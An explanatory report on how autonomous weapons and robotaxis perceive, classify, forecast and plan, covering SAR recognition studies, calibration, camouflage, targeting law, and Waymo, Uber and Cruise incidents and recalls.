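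In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested the classification stage on radar pictures of 40 civilian vehicle models. A network trained on pictures from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil, named the right model in 96.8% of other pictures from those scenes. It was right in 22.8% of pictures from a factory, a town and woodland, compared with the 2.5% expected from guessing.

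To find out why, Shaya blanked out the vehicle in every picture and trained the network again. Using little more than the ground around the blank square, it still named the right vehicle 75.6% of the time in the training scenes, but only 6.9% of the time in the new scenes. When Shaya instead showed the network only the vehicle, accuracy in the new scenes rose from 22.8% to 30.8%, so the background had been misleading the network there.

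However, the shortcut explains only a small part of the loss. The network given only the vehicles scored 94.7% in the training scenes, and its score also fell sharply in the new ones. The vehicles themselves probably looked different there. *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced this collection of pictures, shows that a vehicle's radar picture changes clearly from scene to scene, even at the same viewing angle. Shaya's square was also larger than most of the vehicles, so some ground remained visible.

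A network can score well on a well-known test while relying on the background to identify vehicles. Researchers have used MSTAR, a set of radar pictures of ten military vehicles, for more than 25 years. Shaya's network scored 99.1% on it, and still scored 73.3% when the vehicle was blanked out and only a narrow frame of ground was left. A larger model trained on about 180,000 radar pictures relied on the background even more.

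Accuracy also depended heavily on viewing angle. It averaged 57% when the closest training pictures came from an angle 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Covering more angles did not help when the total number of training pictures stayed the same, because each angle had fewer pictures. Shaya used only 230 pictures per vehicle in these tests, and more pictures might improve accuracy.

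In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) tested eight types of publicly available detector on new military footage from drones in France and ground cameras in Norway. The footage included tanks, ordinary cars, people, snow, rain and trees. The detectors only had to find people and vehicles, not tell a tank from a car. The best one reached an average precision of 29.3%. On the drone footage it reached 18.7%, and extra training on civilian drone pictures raised the best result there to 27.1%. For objects smaller than 32 by 32 pixels seen from the air, no detector reached 10% on a stricter measure that also requires accurately placed boxes around the objects.

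Average precision combines misses and false alarms across many thresholds, so a score of 29% does not mean that the detectors found only 29% of the targets. Some of the low scores came from boxes that left out a tank's gun barrel, which would hardly matter to an operator. None of the detectors had been trained on military pictures. The results show what a group could achieve with downloaded software, and they probably understate what a well-funded army can do with its own data.

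### Why confidence can stay high

In another test, Shaya trained a network on pictures of 30 vehicle models from two viewing angles, 15 and 60 degrees, and of ten more models from 15 degrees only. At 60 degrees, the network named those ten correctly in 9.0% of pictures, compared with 22.4% when the training included no 60-degree pictures of any model. In 89.5% of those pictures, the first network mistook one of the ten for one of the other 30, apparently because it had learned that anything seen from 60 degrees was one of those 30. It did fairly well on the 30, so a user would have had little reason to suspect that it did badly on the rest.

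Shaya calls these mistakes confident, but reports only the network's top answer, not its score. The network also could not answer "unknown". The viewing angle of a radar picture is always known, so Shaya suggests sending a picture to a human analyst whenever the closest training pictures of a candidate vehicle were taken from a very different angle.

Softmax helps explain how a wrong answer can get a high score. Only the differences between raw scores affect the result. Raw scores of −4, −6 and −7 give the same 84% as 4, 2 and 1, although the network has detected much less of what it normally associates with a car. The shares must also add up to 100%, so even an object unlike anything in training is assigned to a known class. Designers can score each class separately, so all the scores can be low, or add software that looks for unfamiliar inputs. But an unfamiliar object may still contain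 a pattern that the network strongly associates with one class. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) links overconfidence to such misleading patterns.

A detector is calibrated if its scores match how often it is right, so that about 80% of detections with a score of 0.8 are correct. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a survey of detection in changed conditions, notes that calibration often breaks under distribution shift, which can make scores too low or too high. According to *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026), earlier experiments found that calibration can get worse even where accuracy partly holds up, though larger models with more training data tend to be both better calibrated and more accurate.

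Clutter can also make a classifier badly calibrated without changing how any object looks. Suppose a classifier learned from scenes in which half the objects were targets, and it reports 95% confidence for every object it flags. That figure is accurate in the 20-object scene, but in the 1,000-object scene only 16% of the flagged objects are targets. If a commander had set a 90% threshold to protect civilians, all the false alarms would still pass it.

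Developers can adjust the scores to make them accurate again, but they need labelled pictures from the new conditions, which a drone over an unfamiliar city doesn't have. Recalibration also doesn't restore lost detail. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment on foggy street scenes in which it improved the scores, but the fog still made objects harder to locate. In another experiment the paper describes, developers set a detector's thresholds on one collection of street pictures and tested it on another, and most of its errors were missed objects. *Teaching in adverse scenes* (2025) found the opposite error in drone pictures taken through dense fog, where detectors can mistake blurred background structures for targets.

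### Camouflage, decoys and false labels

An enemy can create a distribution shift on purpose. Camouflage causes misses by hiding real targets, and decoys cause false alarms by imitating them. If a classifier cannot tell 10 real tanks from the 90 inflatable ones around them, only 10% of its alarms are correct, however well it recognises the shape of a tank.

Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, measured how real camouflage affects a detector trained on 360 pictures of uncamouflaged military vehicles. Its average precision was 86.6% on vehicles without camouflage and 56.8% on vehicles with it. Branches and netting, which break up a vehicle's outline, lowered average precision the most. A covering that changes the surface but leaves the outline mostly intact lowered it less, to 75.4%.

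The researchers then used an image generator to add camouflage to some of the training pictures, which raised the score on camouflaged vehicles to 69.9%. Even plain black bars across the pictures raised it to 62.6%, probably because the detector learned to recognize vehicles that were partly hidden. The generator was less successful with the surface covering, which was rare in its training data, until the researchers gave it real examples. Developers can therefore prepare a detector for camouflage they know about, which gives an enemy a reason to keep inventing new kinds. The test pictures were also mostly close-ups taken from the ground, in which the vehicles were easy to find but hard to tell apart. Camouflage may hide a vehicle completely in pictures taken from a drone.

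The plastic sheeting around propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia is meant to exploit the same weakness by breaking up the tanks' rounded outline. Tom's Hardware reports that the city also has about 240 miles of anti-drone netting. Netting can stop a drone whatever its software has recognised, but sheeting works only if it keeps the software from recognising the tanks. No public evidence yet shows whether it does. If it does, a drone that cannot return to its operator may attack whatever else nearby looks most like a target.

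Small changes can fool a network. Popular Science reports that researchers put tape on a 35 mph speed-limit sign so that the 3 looked more like an 8, and a Tesla in self-driving mode accelerated to 85 mph. In another experiment, a paper label reading "iPod" made an algorithm classify an apple as an iPod. People would hardly fall for that label, though they have always fallen for good decoys.

### What appearance cannot settle

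Under the laws of war, whether an attacker may target a person often depends on what that person is doing. Soldiers become protected when they clearly express an intention to surrender, or when wounds or illness leave them unable to defend themselves, as long as they commit no hostile act. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. When in doubt, the attacker must treat a person as a civilian. Buildings can change status too, so a school may become a lawful target while an army uses it as a headquarters.

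In some cases, an attacker can recognize a protected person or vehicle by a white flag or a red cross, although both depend on the other side not abusing them. In many other cases, the same picture could show either a lawful target or someone the law protects. Suppose 100 drone pictures each show a man with a rifle beside a pickup truck, and that 70 of the men are fighters and 30 are farmers guarding their animals. If nothing in the pictures separates the two groups, the most accurate classifier possible would label all 100 men as fighters and be wrong about 30. Sharper pictures would help only if they showed a difference between the groups.

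Targets are also hard to classify because a soldier's status can change within a second. A soldier who drops a rifle and raises both hands becomes protected but still wears the same uniform. A weapon that last classified the soldier before the surrender will attack a protected person. A wounded soldier lying still may also look exactly like one lying in ambush.

The campaign group Article 36 warns that machines could classify protected people as targets. Its paper *Targeting people* (2019) compares this to "signature strikes", drone attacks on groups of men whose behaviour matched a pattern associated with terrorism but whose names the attackers did not know. Critics challenged those strikes even though people made the decisions. Human judgement does not make up for missing information about who somebody is, but a person can decide that the information is too limited to justify an attack,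 or look for more.

Even a correct legal classification can leave out a reason to hesitate before shooting. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, cite the "naked soldier" cases in the ethics of war, in which some soldiers hesitate to shoot an enemy who is bathing or enjoying the sun, though he is a lawful target. Wood and Rebera argue that designers cannot train a system on every such factor, because people recognise many of them only when they meet them. The argument is stronger against weapons that attack people than against those that attack missiles.

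### Where machines have the advantage

Soldiers misidentify people too, often when they are tired, frightened or short of time. A machine does not get tired, it can combine sensors that no human has, and its owners can accept losing it. CSIS finds that AI has already significantly improved the analysis of drone footage and the recognition and tracking of targets in Ukraine, although people still perform many of the other tasks.

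Combining sensors can greatly reduce false alarms. Suppose that a second sensor also has 95% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate, that its errors are independent of the first one's, and that the system raises an alarm only when both detect a target. In the scene with 10 targets among 1,000 objects, the system then flags about 9 targets and 2.5 other objects, so 78% of its alarms are correct, compared with 16% for one sensor. However, it misses almost 10% of targets instead of 5%. The second sensor does not reduce false alarms if the same objects fool both sensors, as a good decoy may do by having the right shape for a camera and a heater for a thermal camera.

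Looking longer at a motionless tree adds little, for the same reason. A longer look helps most when the object moves or the machine can change its viewpoint, and it can also reveal behaviour. A man who spends 20 minutes digging a ditch is easier to judge than the same man in one frame, as long as the software or a person watching can understand what he is doing.

An expendable machine can take that time. Soldiers at a checkpoint may feel they have to fire at an approaching car before it is close enough to kill them with a bomb. A robot at the same checkpoint could let the car come up to the barrier. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024) notes that many people accept that remote warfare saves lives, but argues that removing people from the battlefield creates fundamental problems. Remote warfare most directly saves the lives of the soldiers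 who stay away. Civilians benefit only if the operators let the machine wait before firing, and an attack drone with a few minutes of battery left cannot wait for long.

The case for machines is strongest where appearance and movement are nearly enough to identify an object and there is little else around, as when a missile flies at a ship over open sea. Wood and Rebera consider a commander who hands the whole targeting process to a machine only for incoming missiles and drones. Even then, the base rate of real threats matters because friendly aircraft may be flying there too. In 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a British jet after misclassifying it as a missile.

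Machines also do better when a person has already done the hardest part, deciding which object is the target. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) describes drones in Ukraine that store the image of a target and stay locked on to it as it moves. Once a pilot has picked out a vehicle, the software only has to find it again in the next frame, among the few objects close to where it last was. The software can still switch to a similar vehicle passing by, and if the pilot picked the wrong vehicle, it will track that one.

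## Predicting what others will do and choosing a path

After labelling the objects around a vehicle, its software estimates where each will be over the next few seconds and picks a path and speed to suit. The software can get this wrong even when the sensors and classifier have worked well, because people change direction, step out from behind things and follow rules that have exceptions.

### How a vehicle forecasts

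The simplest forecast assumes that every object keeps its current speed and direction. The software estimates both from the object's track, which is its recorded positions over the last second or two. If a cyclist covered 5 m in the past second, the software predicts that they will be 10 m further on in two seconds. Such forecasts are accurate for about a second and then get steadily worse.

Robotaxis usually add neural networks trained on recordings of real traffic. The network uses the tracks, the labels and a map of the road to produce several possible trajectories for each road user, with a probability for each trajectory. It might give a car approaching a junction an 80% chance of going straight on, 15% of turning right and 5% of turning left. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that leads the US robotaxi business, uses both a fast and a slow model to predict what other road users will do,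 according to Jones's *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* (2025).

An object's forecast depends partly on its label, since a cyclist and a parked van behave differently. It also depends on what the robotaxi does. A driver waiting to pull out may go if the robotaxi slows and stay put if it doesn't, so the software should forecast the driver's response to each path it considers.

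### How it chooses a path

The planner, the part of the software that chooses a path, generates many candidates, each with its own speeds. It scores each candidate by adding up penalties for things like collision risk, broken traffic rules, hard braking and delay, then picks the one with the lowest total.

Suppose a pedestrian is standing at the kerb ahead of a car. The car loses 1,000 points for a collision and 1 for each second of delay. Suppose also that if the pedestrian steps out, the car has a 50% chance of hitting them at its current speed, a 2% chance if it has slowed down and none if it has stopped.

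| Plan | Delay | Score if the chance of stepping out is 2% | Score if the chance is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0 s | 10 | 0.5 |
| Slow down | 2 s | 2.4 | 2.02 |
| Stop and wait | 8 s | 8 | 8 |

The car slows down with a forecast of 2%, but passes the same pedestrian at full speed with a forecast of 0.1%. The penalties can cause the same mistake. If the penalty for a collision were only 100 points, the car would keep its speed even at 2%. Companies rarely publish their penalties, and some train networks to learn part of the scoring from human driving, so an outsider usually can't tell whether a bad choice came from the forecast or the scoring.

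The car follows the chosen path for only a fraction of a second before the software repeats the whole calculation with new sensor data. This replanning corrects many errors, but it can also undo a correct decision, as it did when Waymo cars stopped for school buses and then drove on.

### People the sensors cannot see

A child behind a parked van has no track, so the software has nothing to extrapolate. It can still treat the edge of the van as a place where somebody might appear, and keep the car slow enough to stop. The speed that this requires depends on the stopping distance:

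d = vt + v²/2a

Here v is the car's speed, t is the delay before the brakes act, and a is the deceleration. In this example, t is 0.5 s and a is 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. At 11 m/s (about 25 mph), the car travels 5.5 m during the delay and another 8.6 m while braking, so it needs about 14 m to stop.

If a child appears 12 m ahead, the car will hit the child at about 5.5 m/s, or 12 mph. Setting d to 12 gives v² + 7v − 168 = 0, so the highest speed at which the car could stop in time is 9.9 m/s, or about 22 mph. On a wet road where the car can manage only 4 m/s², the limit falls to 8 m/s. Eliminating the reaction delay would raise the dry-road limit only to 13 m/s.

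### The Santa Monica collision

On the morning of 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents. The car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school, turned left and driven north at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and hurried across the road between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front of it.

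The Waymo braked and struck her near its right headlight, which means she had almost crossed in front of it. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote assistance worker in Michigan called emergency services.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) reports that, in Waymo's computer model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. With the braking assumed above, that speed matches a driver who takes about 0.8 seconds to brake, which isn't unreasonably slow.

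But the comparison apparently assumes the human starts at the same speed. Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety specialist, told Axios that a careful driver would have slowed down during school drop-off or taken another route, and so would not have needed an emergency stop. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he makes the same objection to companies that call such crashes unavoidable.

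The stopping formula gives his objection some support. A car braking from 17 mph covers about 7.4 m, including the delay, by the time it slows to 6 mph, and about 7.9 m by the time it stops. A car starting at 16 mph would have stopped almost exactly at the point of contact, and one at 15 mph would have had nearly a metre to spare. Other plausible values for the delay and the braking force hardly change this result, although it relies on Waymo's own figure for the speed at contact. The NTSB places the collision in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15 mph one, so the car was within the limit where it hit her.

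Nobody has yet established whether 17 mph was too fast given what the car could detect beforehand. NHTSA opened an investigation (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026) into whether the car was appropriately cautious, given the time of day and the other children, crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the agency, has asked Waymo to release its video, which might show what the girl was doing before she emerged. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

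### Tempe, 2018

The first pedestrian death involving an autonomous test car shows how a forecast can fail when the sensors have seen the person for several seconds. On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software approached at about 44 mph. The NTSB reconstructed the software's output in its 2019 accident report:

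| Seconds before impact | Label | Forecast and plan |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Outside the car's path |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and "other" | Standing still, or moving along the neighbouring lane |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's path; the car plans to steer around |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; too late to steer around |
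| 0.2 | Bicycle | Alarm sounds and the car begins to slow |

Whenever the software changed its label for her, it stopped using her earlier track to forecast her movement. It treated an object labelled "other" as stationary, and it predicted that vehicles and bicycles would keep to their lanes. Uber had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. As a result, the software never forecast that she would keep crossing, even though it had measured her moving steadily across the road for several seconds.

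The system then paused for one second. Uber had programmed this delay before any emergency braking because it was worried about false alarms. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, while the safety driver was supposed to take over. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision after the pause, the system sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

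By the stopping formula, a car at 44 mph needs about 37 m to stop, a distance it covers in 1.9 seconds at that speed. A correct forecast within 3.7 seconds of the software's first detection would still have let the car stop. Even 1.2 seconds before impact, full braking after a half-second delay would have cut the impact speed to about 31 mph. Uber later removed the pause and changed the software to keep an object's track when its label changes.

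### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Models of how pedestrians walk are of little use for predicting the movement of someone another car has just thrown sideways. The robotaxi braked but hit her at roughly 19 mph, and she ended up underneath it.

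The worst error came next, when the software misclassified the collision. Exponent, an engineering firm that analysed the accident for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had detected the impact but placed it on the side of the car. Pulling over after a minor side impact gets a car out of traffic, so the software began to pull over and dragged the woman about 20 feet, at up to 7.7 mph, before the car's final stop.

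A camera on the left side showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs, but did not classify them as part of a person or track them. Exponent concluded that an alert human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to make them remain stopped after this kind of collision.

Cruise's robotaxi did not cause the first impact, according to Electrek's *Waymo says its robotaxis are up to 25x safer for pedestrians* (2025), but the company then misled investigators about the accident. The California State Assembly records that Cruise lost its California permits for both commercial service and driverless testing.

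### Stopped school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and wait until the bus driver turns off the signals. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped at first. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), it then steered around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and drove away past the stop arm.

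In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo attributes such cases to a conflict between two aims. Its cars are meant to wait for school buses, but also to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The second aim had caused no such trouble until a software release of 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way, and the car moved off to make room. The sensors had worked and the car had responded properly at first, but the new prediction method, presumably meant as an improvement, had made the existing feature for avoiding blockages dangerous.

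Waymo's engineers found the problem in October and had updated every car by 17 November. In December the company filed a safety recall for 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 citations and no collisions. But the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations by then and asked Waymo not to operate while children were travelling to and from school. In Topka's *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), an NHTSA official asked the company whether it would comply.

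The violations continued after the update. On 12 January 2026 a Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a bus and prompted a remote assistance worker to say whether it was "a school bus with active signals". The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Human drivers passed the bus too. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) records five other vehicles doing so. The December update had addressed cars wrongly calculating that they were in the way, so it could not prevent a mistake by a remote worker. Another Waymo passed an Austin school bus on 25 March, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

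On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA is examining happened after Waymo had finished the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

That is some evidence of improvement, especially as Austin's buses carry cameras that record passing cars, but it is weaker than a count of violations would be. A citation requires somebody to notice the violation and pursue it, and by Waymo's account the first known case, in September 2025, produced no citation. The period also includes the summer holidays. A better measure would be the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus. NHTSA asked for the number of encounters in its *Information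 Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It also asked for video of each incident, together with the car's planned path and its forecasts for other road users, which would let investigators separate forecasting errors from scoring errors.

### Closed freeway lanes

A lane closed for roadworks may look like the best option to a car's planner because it has no traffic, so the planner has to recognise the closure and give it enough weight. In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes the Bay Area cases to cars that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Elliot Slade, a passenger whose car went through roadworks in May, said it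 sped up with police in the distance.

Waymo restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 vehicles and updated the software. According to the later version of its filing with NHTSA, the update made the cars better at recognizing construction zones, ranked those zones higher among hazards and slowed a car when it might be inside one. Waymo also made changes to identify planned roadworks in advance and give remote assistance staff more ways to help. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

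Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo counted another eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November, when its cars entered an active construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame. Waymo says none of these eleven incidents caused a collision or an injury. On 10 November, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and briefly drove on to the shoulder.

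On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The department acted because incidents had recurred after corrections made in the spring, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. To get the ban lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. The company has also stopped freeway rides in its other markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*), but is continuing freeway tests with specialists at the wheel.

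### Officers directing traffic

A police officer's hand signal overrides the traffic lights, and it stays in force when a lorry drives between the officer and the car. On 8 May 2026, a Waymo stopped at an officer's signal, but moved forward after cross-traffic hid the officer and the junction looked clear. It collided with a vehicle coming out from behind a large obstruction. The most detailed description is in *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, a summary of Waymo's filing by the car-news site AutoSpies.

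The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* confirms the basic facts, including the temporary obstruction. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November and filed a recall on 19 November, along with a second recall over closed freeway lanes.

Keeping the order in memory for longer would have prevented this collision, but a car also has to detect when an order no longer applies. If the officer waves traffic on or leaves while the car cannot see them, the car will block the junction by continuing to wait. Human drivers check whether the order still applies by watching what other drivers do or by edging forward until they can see the officer again.

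### What the repeated repairs show

Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* counted the June recall over construction zones as Waymo's sixth, so the two in November bring the total to at least eight. A May recall concerned flooded roads. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might slow for a flooded lane but not stop.

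Waymo reports far fewer serious crashes per mile than human drivers have, so many recalls do not mean that a car is more dangerous than a human driver. A software recall can also be a sign that a company finds and fixes its errors. Once Waymo had a repair for the school-bus problem, it updated every car in 12 days, faster than anyone could retrain three thousand human drivers.

The recurrences are more worrying than the number of recalls. Road engineers treat "closed lane" as one category, but it covers a ramp with a sign across it, a row of cones with gaps, and a lane next to a more urgent hazard. A repair based on past incidents may not cover the next variation. The school-bus violations also had at least two causes, a wrong prediction and a wrong answer from a remote worker, and fixing the first did not fix the second.

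A fleet often meets situations that a single driver rarely sees. According to NHTSA in October 2025, Waymo's roughly 2,000 cars were driving about two million miles a week. A situation that arises once in a million miles would come up twice a week for that fleet, but about once in 77 years for a person driving 13,000 miles a year. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) links to reports that Waymo plans a fleet of 20,000. At the same mileage per car, that fleet would meet the situation 20 times a week. Even if a repair prevented 90% of the failures in that situation, the larger fleet would have as many failures each week as the smaller fleet had before the repair.

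Waymo's most dependable way so far to stop its cars from entering closed freeway lanes has been to keep them off freeways. At the end of November, the company was still working on software that would let them return.

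## When many machines act at once

All of Waymo's cars run the same software, so if a flaw sends one of them past a school bus, the whole fleet has that flaw. If the cars encounter the situation that triggers it at different times, the company can repair the software between incidents. It can't do so when many cars encounter that situation at once, or when one machine's error causes the next machine to make an error.

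### The same mistake in every machine

Suppose 100 human drivers reach a confusing junction and each has a 1% chance of stopping in the middle of it. If their mistakes are independent, one driver stops on average, and the chance that ten or more stop is less than one in ten million. Now suppose the drivers are replaced by 100 cars with identical software, which has a 1% chance of failing at the junction and stopping every car. The average is still one stopped car, but 99 times out of 100 no car stops, and once in 100 times a common-cause failure stops the whole fleet.

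Real fleets fall between these extremes. Identical software makes the same mistake only when it receives similar inputs, and cars on different streets usually don't. For many cars to fail together, something has to affect them all at once, such as a power cut or a faulty update. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre (2016) describes how the onboard computers of eight US F-22 fighters all shut down in 2007 when the jets crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The date line's location was well known, but testing had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software.

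Scharre, then at the Center for a New American Security in Washington, compares weapons by their damage potential, which is the harm a failing weapon could do before a person can correct it. He imagines the same targeting flaw in four weapons that attack radars:

| Weapon | How it finds a target | What the flaw could do |
|---|---|---|
| HARM missile | A person fires it at a known or likely radar, and it flies for about 4.5 minutes | Hit one wrong target close to the intended one |
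| Harpy drone | It searches a wide area for more than 2.5 hours, then destroys itself in the attack | Hit one wrong target anywhere in that area |
| Reusable drone, with approval (hypothetical) | It searches a wide area, and a person approves each strike | Misdirect one missile before the person stops approving strikes |
| Reusable drone, without approval (hypothetical) | It searches a wide area and strikes by itself | Hit wrong targets until its ammunition runs out |

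An army that has launched 50 of these weapons has to multiply the last column by 50. Scharre contrasts this with human soldiers, who vary so much that thousands of them are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. That is less true of soldiers who share training and orders. Operators who have all learned to trust the same machine may all approve the same wrong target.

### When every car asks for help

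One event that affects many machines can also overload the people who assist them. Suppose a fleet of 100 robotaxis normally sends a total of one request for help every ten minutes. Three assistants can each clear two requests a minute, so they can handle 60 times the normal load. Then a power cut knocks out the traffic lights, and 60 cars ask for help at once. The assistants need ten minutes to answer them all, and the average car waits about five minutes, perhaps in the middle of a junction.

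A long power cut is worse, because a car that has crossed one dark junction soon reaches another. Suppose each moving car now needs help every 12.5 minutes. With all 100 cars moving, the assistants receive eight requests a minute, two more than they can clear. Waiting cars send no new requests, so the queue levels off at about 25 cars, each waiting about four minutes.

If chaotic streets make each request take two minutes to answer instead of half a minute, the assistants can answer only 1.5 requests a minute. About 81 cars then end up waiting 54 minutes each, which is 13 times as long as with half-minute answers, even though each answer takes only four times as long.

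### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistance worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and they wait for the answer. Waymo's first public explanation, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests created a backlog. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

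Waymo (2026) later told the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi passenger services, that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. The cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of the stops, and people had to retrieve them after the rest. By Waymo's account, the cars had no notable trouble with dark signals in the first few hours. Requests surged at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended service at about 5:55 p.m.

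*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency also filed on behalf of the emergency services, describes problems before and after those times. Firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m. had to move a Waymo that was blocking traffic so that more crews could get in. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, most of it on hold, by the city's estimate. A stalled Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire.

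The city counted 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended service. Suspending rides prevents new trips, but a car already stuck at a junction still needs a response to its request for help or somebody to move it.

Neither set of figures isolates the effect of the power cut on the cars. Waymo's stops include ordinary ones, such as waiting to merge in heavy traffic, and the company keeps its usual numbers confidential. The city's count is probably too low, because staff put emergencies ahead of paperwork. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, writes that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused stops with cars. SFCTA also reports that Waymo apologised at a hearing in March 2026 but would not disclose how long its cars had blocked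 traffic or how many cars it had for each remote operator.

Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" rather than a failure of the cars' software. But the number of staff Waymo needed depended on how often the software requested help. Waiting for confirmation, a cautious choice for one car, was harmful when hundreds of cars did it at once. The cars also obstructed one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS) points out that one robotaxi may have to move before another can, which is hard to arrange if the software and the remote staff treat each car separately.

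The power cut also affected some of Waymo's own facilities. *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (Axios, 2025) reports that the outage knocked out mobile networks too, which could have cut cars off from remote staff. Waymo attributes the delays to the number of requests and does not mention the networks, so it is unclear whether network failures contributed.

Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests for help with dark traffic signals. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for help less often. This should shorten the queue, but it makes the whole fleet depend on one piece of shared information. If somebody marks the wrong region, every car there will act on the same mistake.

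### Errors that pass from one machine to the next

An error can also start in a single machine and spread because other machines react to it. How far it spreads depends on r, the average number of further actions each action sets off. If r is 0.5, one mistaken action sets off half an action on average, then a quarter, and so on. The total, including the first action, is 1/(1 − r), which comes to two. If r is 0.9, the total is ten. If r is 1 or more, the total has no limit, and the chain ends only when somebody intervenes or the machines run out of something, such as ammunition.

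Speed determines how much happens before anyone can intervene. If r is 2 and each reaction takes five seconds, the machines take 4,096 actions in the round one minute after the first error. If a person takes ten minutes to approve each reaction, no reaction has occurred by then. Fast reactions are most dangerous when r is close to or above 1, because a chain with r well below 1 soon dies out at any speed.

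Stock markets have had such chain reactions. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10% of its value within minutes in a "flash crash". US regulators concluded that an automated program had made a sale in 20 minutes that would normally have taken several hours, and that other high-speed trading programs had reacted to it. As Scharre notes, later evidence casts doubt on that explanation of the trigger, and in 2015 prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market. In either case, the automated reactions made the fall worse. Regulators responded with "circuit breakers", which stop trading when prices drop too quickly, but no regulator can stop both sides in a war.

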